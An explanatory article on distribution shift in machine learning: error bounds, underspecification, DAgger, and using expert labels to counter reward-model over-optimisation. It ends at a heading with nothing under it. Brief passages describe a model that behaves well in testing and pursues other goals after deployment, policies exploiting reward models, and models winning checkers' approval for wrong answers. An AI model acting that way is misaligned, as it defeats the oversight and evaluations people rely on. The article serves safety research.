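# Distribution shift between training and deployment, and whether human labels can replace out-of-distribution generalisation

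## What is the problem with training on one distribution and deploying on another?

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers train a machine-learning model on and the cases people later use it on. Developers may train a classifier on one hospital's scans and install it in another hospital, or fit a forecasting model to past years and ask it about future ones. Performance often drops when the cases change, and the model's performance on its training cases does little to predict the drop. Safety researchers care about this because developers can test a system only on the cases they have, while its benefits and harms come from the cases it handles later. One proposed remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new cases and train the model on those.

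D is the training distribution, the cases for which labelled data already exist, and D* is the deployment distribution, the cases on which people will use the model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2020 with an example from forecasting. Each case pairs a question x with an answer y. D holds questions from the last few years, whose answers everybody now knows. D* holds questions about the coming years, which somebody needs answered in order to plan. The usual approach is to fit a neural network f to D and then use f(x*) as the answer to each new question x*. Forecasting is a clean example because the true answers for D* do not exist yet, so nobody can remove the shift by gathering more data. In other settings developers can widen D, and often should, but the world keeps changing after they stop collecting data.

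A model shows i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) generalisation when it performs well on new cases drawn independently from the same distribution as its training cases. Developers routinely test for this by setting aside a random part of the data from D and scoring the model on it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on cases from a different distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that ordinary training does not determine whether a model will generalise in this way, because it minimises only the average error on data from D.

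### Two curves with the same past

Suppose that D records how many households in some country subscribe to a new service. The count starts at 100 and doubles every year, and the records run from year 0 to year 5. The questions in D* concern years 10 to 20. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives a formula that covers both of the obvious candidates:

N(t) = K·N₀·e^(rt) / (K − N₀ + N₀·e^(rt))

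Here N₀ is the starting count, r the growth rate and K a ceiling. With a finite K this is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears the ceiling. As K becomes arbitrarily large, the formula turns into plain exponential growth, N₀·e^(rt). Setting N₀ to 100, r to the rate that doubles the count each year, and K to one million for the logistic curve gives these values:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
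|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,190 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 92,897 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 766,198 |
| 20 | 104,857,600 | 990,554 |

In year 5, the last year on record, the curves differ by ten households, or 0.3 per cent, which an ordinary miscount would hide. By year 20 they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. This example is typical. According to *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), logistic growth stays close to exponential growth as long as the quantity is far below its ceiling.

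Better measurements of early growth cannot always reveal where a curve will level off. Three exact values determine a logistic curve, but only if we already know the process is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) constructs a family of S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and only then bend. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish them.

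So the forecast for year 20 depends on the learner's prior, or inductive bias, as well as the data. The prior is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data equally well. A person who knows that the country has a million households can reject the exponential curve because it predicts 105 million subscribing households, but a curve-fitting program that has only the six counts has no grounds for doing so.

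A neural network's prior is implicit in how it is trained. Training may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent reaches most easily, or the one that performs best when parts of it are dropped at random. Christiano objects that none of these comes close to what a person would ideally believe after taking in all of D.

### Ties that training breaks arbitrarily

An epidemic model shows how arbitrary the choice between equally good fits can be. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an outbreak in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Its course depends on two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period τ. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/τ, so the early data determine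 only that difference. For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 a day with five infectious days gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with twenty infectious days. By the usual formula for such models, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58 per cent in the second. The two fitted curves plotted in the paper have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned one or the other depending on its starting value of τ.

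The simulation removed every other difficulty, since the data came from the same kind of model that the program was fitting. Epidemiologists facing the real problem use outside knowledge, such as how long patients shed virus (which bears on τ) and how often people meet (which bears on β).

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from D. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the best model on D is the wrong one for D*. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. The marks helped predict cancer in D but would be missing in a clinic where the classifier was part of the diagnosis. Under underspecification, by contrast, a suitable model may well be among the top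 scorers on D, but its score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

This also happens outside simulations. The same team used British medical records to build 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of stand-ins. The models did about equally well on held-out British patients. On patients the study classed as "non-British", their accuracy varied far more, and a model's rank in the British group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135), so picking the best model on D would have been close to picking at random. In applications from image recognition to medical records, the team also found that deep networks differing only in small details of training, such as the random seed, performed very differently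 under shift.

Models do not always fail on new distributions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict web text, and people found that it could run a text adventure game quite well. But we cannot predict from a good score on D whether a model will do well in a given case.

People have the missing fact in the example of the million households, but they don't always have it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a different curve to METR's data on 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Their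 projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens while METR's rises ever faster. Their curve has the smaller error on the past data, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and they do not treat the comparison as rigorous. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either view. On their account, the answer depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which is a question for people who know the field. Anyone labelling a question about 2028 from those data would have had to choose between the two projections.

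### Incompetence and misdirected competence

A model that generalises badly may become incompetent. Its forecasts for 2030 turn into noise, and a planner who looks at them will probably discard them. But a model can also keep all its skill and apply it to something nobody wanted.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand wall. Reaching the wall therefore meant reaching the coin, so during training an agent that had learned to head for the wall looked just like one that had learned to collect coins. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, a wall-seeking agent still cleared the obstacles but headed for the wall instead of the coin.

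The same problem can arise in forecasting. Suppose the answers in D come from official statistics. One network could fit them by predicting what will happen, and another by predicting what the statistical office will publish. The two are indistinguishable while the office's figures are accurate. If the figures go wrong in later years, the second network will continue to produce fluent, plausible forecasts of the wrong quantity. Users would have a hard time noticing, especially on questions they can't check independently. Labels on D* would expose the error only if the labellers had a better source than the office's figures.

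### Letting people do the generalising

Christiano built up to his proposal through two easier cases. The first uses no machine learning. A person reads everything in D, learns what they can from it, and then spends some time on each question in D*. For the subscription counts, they could do this in an afternoon by reading the six numbers, looking up the number of households, and writing down a forecast for each year. This method works only if D is short enough to read, D* is short enough to answer by hand, and the user is content with human-level forecasts.

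In the second case, D* is too large for people to forecast every question. They forecast a random sample, developers train f to predict what those people would say, and f answers the rest. D must still be small enough for the forecasters to learn what they need from it, unless each question depends on only a small part of D that they can read when they reach that question. Human-level accuracy must also still be good enough. The sample has to be random because if the forecasters picked the questions they found easy, the remaining questions would form a different distribution, which would reintroduce the shift.

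Under the proposal, f trains on questions of the same kind as those it will answer, and developers can pay for more labels until it predicts the forecasters' answers well. The forecasters extrapolate from past to future, so f only has to generalise from the sampled questions to others in the same pool. A reader objected that this only relocates the problem, since f is still a neural network with an odd prior. For typical answers, the training setup seems to meet that objection, though Christiano conceded that it bounds only average quality and that failures too rare to appear in the sample need some other treatment. f will also learn the forecasters' mistakes. If they wrongly expect exponential growth, f will learn to predict it too, and more labels from the same people will make it repeat the error more reliably.

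Neither easy case holds once D is large. D may contain billions of examples, and a neural network can train on all of them, while a forecaster has time for only a few pages of background. Prosaic machine learning means fitting a network directly to the available data with known methods and relying on however it happens to generalise. A safer method is competitive with prosaic machine learning if its performance and cost are close enough that developers would not have to give up much to use it. Christiano argues that safety, as well as commercial success, depends on being competitive, because people who hold to an inferior method are always liable to slip back to the more efficient one.

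A commenter on the proposal, jon crescent, summarised the problem, and Christiano agreed with the summary. The training distribution D differs from the deployment distribution D*, and we would rather not depend on a network's out-of-distribution generalisation from one to the other. We would rather train a model on a person's labels for D*, which requires only i.i.d. generalisation. This is enough if the person can label D* well without having learned from D. But D* may be very hard, and the result has to beat prosaic machine learning, so a person who has not learned from D must do better on D* than a model trained on D.

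That last requirement is hard to meet. (In his replies, Christiano asks for a little less, only that the forecasts be as good as the ordinary network's.) The person has a better prior but far less data than the network, and which matters more depends on the question. Here, one fact about the number of households helped more than any amount of curve-fitting could. If the question had been which households will cancel next month, a network trained on millions of customer records would very likely beat someone with a few pages of notes. Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, tries to give people the benefit of D in a form they can use, by searching for background knowledge that they find plausible and that accounts for the data.

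Whether labels can replace OOD generalisation then depends on three things. The first is what a labelled sample of D* guarantees about the model's answers to the unlabelled questions. The second is whether people can supply the right labels, since some of the questions are as open as the future course of AI progress. The third is how much money the labels cost and how much performance is lost, compared with training on D and accepting whatever generalisation results.

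## What does a labelled sample from deployment guarantee?

A team with labels for a random sample of D* can train the model on some of them, which should make it better at questions of that kind, and hold the rest back for a test. The guarantee comes from the test. If the finished model answers n fresh random cases from D* without an error, its error rate over the whole of D* is probably low, and the team can calculate how low.

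### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the model is wrong on a fraction p of D*. It answers one random case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad model may get through the test by luck, so we choose a small number δ, the risk of this that we will accept. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gets from there to a bound with one inequality:

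(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/n, the right-hand side is smaller than δ, so a model that bad would pass without an error less than a fraction δ of the time. After a clean test we can therefore say, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If 3,000 labelled cases contain no errors, the bound on the error rate is then 0.1 per cent, which still allows about 1,000 errors over a million uses.

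The 95 per cent describes the method of testing. Of the models with error rates above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty would pass such a test. It is not the probability that this particular model is good. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, makes this point about the same bound.

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 4,600 clean cases instead of 3,000. Showing a lower error rate can take far more, because the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the rate. To show that a model errs less than once in a million uses, a team would need about three million clean labels. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it was trained, so a trillion-parameter network and a simple rule of thumb get the same bound from the same clean test.

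This is an average-case guarantee. It limits how often the model fails over D*, but doesn't show which inputs it fails on or how much the failures matter. The 1,000 wrong answers could be off only in the last decimal place, or they could all be answers to the few questions that someone relies on for a budget decision. A worst-case guarantee would hold for every input, and no finite sample can provide one, because it will usually miss a failure that is rare enough.

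Most existing safety tests of language models are too small to show that a model's rate of harmful answers is below even 0.1 per cent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to eight public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and if a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate is 0.14 per cent. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73 per cent chance of giving none to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. The bound also holds only for prompts like these, which testers compiled to provoke harm, and not for whatever users will type.

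Few useful models get 3,000 cases right in a row. When a model makes k errors in n cases, Langford's simplest bound is

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 30 errors in 3,000, this gives a bound of 3.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 1.4 per cent and is instant on a computer, so the short formula is useful mainly for seeing how the bound shrinks as n grows. Forecasts are seldom exactly right, so the team also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, for example an answer more than 10 per cent away from the labeller's.

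### Conditions on the sample

Langford remarks that his results assume only that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution in question, and that nobody can verify this assumption. In his example of predicting rain, a hundred consecutive days contain less information than a hundred scattered ones, because wet days come in runs. Forecasting questions also cluster. If a sample of 3,000 questions covers only 30 countries, a misunderstanding about one country can affect a hundred cases at once, so the sample is only as informative as a much smaller independent one.

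The sample also has to come from the cases the model will handle in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closer to this than most work does. It simulates deployment with data from about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series will misbehave. But the data exclude temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and all traffic from the API or the coding tool Codex. The paper acknowledges that its estimates are most representative of the remaining traffic. A firm that builds a product on the API has a different D* and would need its own sample.

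The test cases must be new to the model. A network that has memorised 3,000 labels will score perfectly on those 3,000 cases, however badly it does on others. Testing many models on one sample and keeping a winner causes a milder version of this problem. With k candidates, the risk that some bad model passes by luck is up to k times as large, and the bound becomes ln(k/δ)/n. For 1,000 candidates and 3,000 cases without an error, the bound rises only from 0.1 to 0.33 per cent. A labelled sample of the "non-British" patients could therefore have shown which of the 1,000 eye-pressure models of D'Amour and colleagues worked on those patients, which more testing on the British patients could not have done.

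The model must also stay the same after the test. A team that finds an error and retrains has a new model, which needs a fresh sample. Suppose the team draws 3,000 new cases each time, but retraining never helps and every version errs on 0.1 per cent of D*. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in its test. After 14 rounds, the chance that at least one version has made no errors is better than even. If the team then reports only that round, the stated confidence is wrong.

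Some methods let testers look at the results as they go. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and this bound stays valid whenever testers decide to stop. It uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, because if there are many of these, there are probably others still to find. A team that keeps discovering and cataloguing failures learns more from this bound than from the zero-error bound, which is of no use after the first error.

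Finally, the labels have to be right. The test counts disagreements between the model and the labellers, so a model that copies their mistakes will pass.

### Testing only on D

Labels on D* cost money, and labels on D already exist. Under two assumptions, a test on D also limits the error on D*. One is that the labelling rule is the same, so that an input with a given right answer under D has the same right answer under D*. The other is that no input is more than w times as likely under D* as under D. Then

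error on D* = Σ D*(x) ≤ w · Σ D(x) = w × error on D

where both sums run over the inputs x that the model gets wrong. A model with 1 per cent error on D can therefore have up to 20 per cent error on D* if w is 20.

This can happen. Suppose a condition appears in 1 per cent of scans at the hospital that supplied the training data and in 20 per cent at a specialist clinic. A classifier that gets exactly those scans wrong has an error rate of 1 per cent at the hospital and 20 per cent at the clinic. To guarantee an error rate of 0.1 per cent at the clinic from tests at the hospital, a team would have to show a rate of 0.005 per cent at the hospital. That takes about 60,000 cases without an error, whereas 3,000 from the clinic would be enough. The team would also have to know w, and without labels from the clinic it could not tell whether the rule had changed.

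When D* contains inputs that D never produces, w is infinite and there is no bound. The model could be wrong on all of those inputs and still be right on every input from D. Forecasting inherently has this problem. The subscription records end before the first year in the questions, so the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Leaving the year out of the questions would make them overlap but break the other assumption, because "how many households subscribe?" has different right answers in year 5 and year 15.

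A larger sample from D does not always make up for the mismatch. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that a learner that must choose its classifier from a fixed class can need data from D* itself. Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why this might happen. The best line depends on where most of the cases lie, so the best line for D may fit D* poorly.

### The term that needs the missing labels

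A well-known result covers cases where the density ratio is useless. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set H of models that training might return. For yes-or-no questions, they show that every model h in H satisfies

error on D* ≤ error on D + ½ · d(D, D*) + λ

with a further allowance for estimating d from finite samples.

The quantity d depends on how often two models in H disagree with each other. For each pair, the rate of disagreement on D may differ from the rate on D*, and d is twice the largest such difference. The exponential and logistic curves from the last section would produce a large difference, if we count a disagreement whenever their forecasts differ by more than 10 per cent. Measuring d takes no labels, since it depends only on whether models agree with each other. Finding the pair with the largest difference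 is computationally hard, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate d by training a classifier to tell cases of D from cases of D* and measuring how well it succeeds.

λ is the smallest total error, on D plus D*, that any single model in H achieves. Call that model h*. The proof goes from h to the truth by way of h*. On D*, h can be wrong no more often than h* is wrong plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That disagreement is at most half of d larger on D* than on D. And on D, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is no more often than their two error rates added together. Putting the pieces together gives the bound.

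So λ includes the error of h* on D*, which nobody can calculate without labels from D*. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, with enough of those labels to estimate λ, there would be no need to adapt a model from D.

Their example of a spam filter shows how λ can be large. A filter learns from the mail of existing users, and a new user installs it. Suppose the new user gets exactly the same kinds of mail as everybody else but wants to read the newsletters, which make up 30 per cent of the mail and which the others all mark as spam. The inputs match, so d is zero. A filter that makes no errors for the old users is wrong on 30 per cent of the new user's mail. λ is also 30 per cent, because any filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new one. A few dozen labels from the new user would reveal the problem, but no amount of their unlabelled mail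 would, because it looks the same as everybody else's.

Developers who assume that λ is small are relying on knowledge of the subject. Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ in their experiments on Amazon reviews, reasoning that people praise different products in much the same words. That is reasonable for reviews, but their estimate of the distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was still so large that the bound on the error exceeded 50 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. They used the bound to compare ways of training, not as a numerical guarantee, and its shape matched the measured errors fairly well.

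*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, a method without labels from D* needs these assumptions. The paper considers three: the inputs are similar, some model in the class does well on both distributions, and the labelling rule is the same. If either of the first two fails, the other assumptions are not enough to ensure success. The paper also examines a popular remedy, which gives a training case more weight if cases like it are common in D*. In some pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, this correction greatly improves the result for one and badly damages it for the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that the later bounds also include terms for training error and for the distance between inputs, and warns that closing the distance may still not be enough.

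Data from D can still be useful once labels from D* arrive. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how to weight the two kinds of data in training. In an example with settings close to their review data, labels from D* should get all the weight once there are about 3,130 of them, and even unlimited data from D would then only do harm. But this figure comes from minimising an upper bound, and it applies to a simple classifier with 1,600 word features. The threshold rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, so a large neural network could still benefit from D with many more labels from D*. The zero-error bound holds for any training mixture if the team tests on a random sample of D*.

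### Is random checking anything new?

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano's proposal by asking whether i.i.d. data is the source of its benefits. He accepted that such data brings guarantees, because performance on held-out cases then tracks performance in deployment. But he argued that even i.i.d. performance depends on the prior.

His argument is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem. If a learner is given the answers to six of ten yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, there are sixteen ways to answer the other four, and all of them fit the six known answers. Averaged over the sixteen, every learner gets two of the four right, whatever its method. A learner that does better in practice does so because its prior favours patterns that occur in the world. So even with labels on D*, the network still needs its prior to generalise from the labelled samples to the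 rest of D*, though no longer from D to D*. Similarly, Langford's framework can measure how well a classifier has learned, but cannot establish beforehand that learning is possible for a given problem.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, agreed with the theorem but doubted that it mattered for safety. He argued that a model with a prior unsuited to the problem would do badly on the held-out cases, so nobody would deploy it. The zero-error bound supports his argument, since it holds for any model with any prior. Hubinger worried about a prior that favours models which behave well in testing and pursue something else afterwards. Training and deployment always differ in some respect, if only in the date, and a model could respond to the difference. Shah agreed that truly i.i.d. data is never available.

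Hubinger's alternative was verifiability, the ability to check any of the model's answers against the procedure that defines the right answer. In Christiano's proposal, the right answer is whatever a person would say after consulting the background knowledge, so a checker can check any answer by asking the person. Some other schemes lack this property because they define the right answer by an imaginary hierarchy of people consulting one another, which is far too large for anybody to run. If checkers choose at random which of the deployed model's answers to examine, they get a representative sample of its behaviour in use. Hubinger admitted that verifiability is hard to achieve across a wide range of questions, because some procedure must be able to justify every answer starting from what people know.

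Shah couldn't see how this differed from what everybody already does. In his example, D is the daily counts of new COVID cases for the last 14 days, and D* is the counts for the next 14. People use a formula for exponential growth as background knowledge to label random days in D*, and a model learns to predict their labels. Shah asked how verifiability would help if the model followed the formula until some outside event and then reported a billion cases. Hubinger answered that random checks on the model's actual predictions enforce the guarantee, whereas trusting the i.i.d. assumption only presumes it. Shah saw no need for a new word, because he thought this was just a validation set. The checkers randomly split the deployment cases into those they examine and those they don't, then apply the ordinary i.i.d. argument to the two parts.

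Shah is right about the mathematics. The derivation of the zero-error bound requires the test cases and the later cases to come from the same distribution, and does not involve the training cases. Hubinger's point is still useful as a matter of emphasis, because it shows which of the two matches the guarantee depends on. They eventually agreed on Shah's formulation, which is that matching the training data to the validation data is about capability, because it makes the model likely to score well, while safety is about matching the validation data to the deployment data so that the score is believable.

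They did not settle a further step that Hubinger proposed. A checker could look at the model's answer together with a justification for it, and accept the answer if the justification shows that the labelling procedure would have given the same result. This can't be harder than producing a label independently and comparing it with the answer, because the checker can always do that instead, and it might take much less work. Shah objected that the proposal assumes people are convinced only by what is true. Hubinger shared the concern, but replied that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, already depends on a very similar assumption.

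The zero-error bound shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that checkers accept a fraction a of the wrong answers they examine. Then they catch errors at a rate of p(1 − a) instead of p, and n acceptances in a row give

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / (n(1 − a))

If half of the wrong answers come with a convincing justification, 3,000 acceptances give a bound on the error rate of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. If nine in ten do, the bound is 1 per cent. Training a model to win its checkers' approval may raise this share (a), and measuring it requires some labels that do not depend on the model's own arguments.

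## How can people label what a deployed model meets, and what does it cost?

Suppose people judge a model's outputs correctly whenever they look, but only have time to look at some of them. They could label a random sample of D*, which works as long as the model doesn't influence the cases it gets, but many models do. If a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, its next inputs show the road from the kerb. If a planner believes a model's forecast of 900,000 subscribing households and builds a network for them, next year's questions will be about a country that has this network. D* then depends on the model, so a sample taken before training becomes less representative as training changes what the model does.

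### Learning from an expert who never leaves the road

Robotics researchers met this problem early because they often train controllers by imitation. For example, a computer records what an expert driver sees and does, and developers train a controller to predict the driver's actions from the view. If the controller makes a small error, it ends up somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy, so it is likely to make another error.

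Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the controller chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the situations that the expert reaches. Then

cost of the controller ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

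For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss can also be large. If a car has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the road at each step, and then never gets back and incurs the maximum loss at every step, the expected extra loss is about 37. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.01 per cent, the expected extra loss is about 0.5 over 100 steps and 2.0 over 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the loss.

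Ross and colleagues proposed a loop called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels for the situations that the controller itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first controller on the recording.
2. The controller performs the task, and developers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
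4. Developers add these labels to all the earlier ones and train a new controller on the whole collection.

They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the controller that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert may take control part of the time, because a poorly trained controller acting alone can spend the whole run in states that no competent controller would reach.

The loop gives a better bound because it measures the error rate somewhere else. Let ε now be the controller's rate of disagreement with the expert on the situations that the controller reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To compare the controller with the expert, imagine a run in which the controller acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the controller one more step adds at most u, and only if the two disagree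 there. Adding up these increases over all T steps gives

cost of the controller ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

With 100 steps, a 1 per cent error rate and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. If recovering from an error adds up to 5, then u = 5 and the extra cost is at most 5. But if nobody can recover from an error, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 100 again.

A controller with 1 per cent error on the expert's situations may have a much higher error rate on the situations it reaches by itself, and the loop is meant to reduce that second rate. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the controllers meets the bound, up to a constant. In the bound, ε is the error of the best single controller in the class on all the situations gathered so far. If the class is too simple to copy the expert in those situations, ε stays high however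 many labels the expert provides. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a training method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed controller. With a fixed number of runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with the square of T.

In practice they needed far fewer. They trained a controller to steer a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert supplying about 1,000 labels for each lap. Plain imitation did not improve with more of the expert's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell after 15, or about 15,000 labels. In Super Mario Bros., the imitating controller often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some way back and never showed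 what to do right next to one. DAgger's controller got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations and the controller learned to get out of them. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so labelling took only computing time.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the extra cost of plain imitation can grow in proportion to T instead of T². The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that one policy covers all the steps, and that the class of policies includes the expert's own. It also requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. The analysis bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run. An imitator that departs in 1 per cent of 100-step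 runs adds at most 1 to the expected cost. The car with a 1 per cent error rate at each step does much worse because it departs in 63 per cent of its runs.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under those assumptions, labelling the situations the learner reaches cannot improve on plain imitation unless developers know more about the class of policies. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and once they had put the rewards on a common scale, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. They still think the benefits others have reported from fresh labels are probably real, and that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain them. The controller in the kart experiment was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and is unlikely to have been able to copy a person's steering exactly, so one of the assumptions probably fails there. The choice between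 the two methods also depends on whether an expert can stay available throughout training to label new situations in every round.

### Reward models that go out of date

A language model also chooses each word based on the words it has already written. Ross and colleagues tested a small version of this with a program that read handwritten words letter by letter, using its last guess to help with the next. The program got 83.6 per cent of the letters right when it was trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5 per cent when it was trained with DAgger, which used the program's own guesses instead.

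The shift is larger when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model, or policy, writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People can't score them all, so developers train a reward model to predict people's scores. The reward model's training distribution D is the set of answers that people have scored, and its D* is whatever the policy writes next. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake. After a while, the reward model's scores keep rising while the scores people would give start to fall. This is called over-optimisation. As in DAgger, the remedy is for people to score some of the new answers and for developers to retrain the reward model on them.

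In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how many expert judgements this takes. They studied tasks that an expert can judge well, but where there are too few experts or too little time to judge everything. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each one and scored it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for an alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. The reward model, which Ye and Benton call a proxy, was based on the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

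They report results as the performance gap recovered:

(score reached − starting score) / (best attainable score − starting score)

All these scores come from the expert. To find the best attainable score, they trained the policy directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Further training made the outputs all alike, so they stopped the runs by hand. A recovery of 100 per cent therefore means matching the score at which they stopped, and the true limit may be higher.

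Without the expert's critiques, the proxy became unreliable within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score fell. This closed 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans.

Ye and Benton's first way of improving the proxy was to change its instructions and leave its weights alone. The expert model wrote a marking guide, or rubric, from ten graded examples. Ye and Benton generated several guides this way and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on several hundred other examples. They trained the policy for 50 steps against the average score from those three, then had the expert grade 100 new outputs. They repeated this until the expert's score dropped, then collected new critiques and wrote new guides. Writing a guide took only ten grades, so most of the expert's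 work in this loop went on choosing between guides and checking the new outputs.

In the second method, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. This required a large first batch, because training on a small one made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before. After every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the expert graded a batch of the policy's latest outputs, and they trained the proxy on that batch too.

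| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric in its instructions | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewer grades | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

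These results are compared with training directly on the expert's scores. Rubrics did not help Haiku, since the unmodified proxy recovered slightly more. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may gain less from explicit grading instructions. Putting graded examples into the proxy's instructions was no better overall. It reached about 35 per cent for stories when each topic had its own examples, and did not improve results for plans.

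The critiques were important. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This is encouraging for work with people, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between a score of 71 and one of 74.

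To test whether fresh grades mattered, they retrained the original Qwen policy once against each round's proxy. Training against the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gap, but training against the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training and diverged only after several hundred steps, when the policy had changed. The later proxies had also learned from more grades in total, so the comparison does not separate the effect of newer labels from that of more labels. The kart experiment separates them better, because plain imitation didn't improve there even as it received more labels from the expert's laps.

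A good match between proxy and expert at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about how training will go. A simple approximation implies that training against a proxy should raise the expert's score whenever their scores are positively correlated for each prompt. In the story runs, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and estimates based on this approximation still mostly predicted a rise. Measuring the correlation took on the order of a thousand expert grades.

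### What the grades would cost

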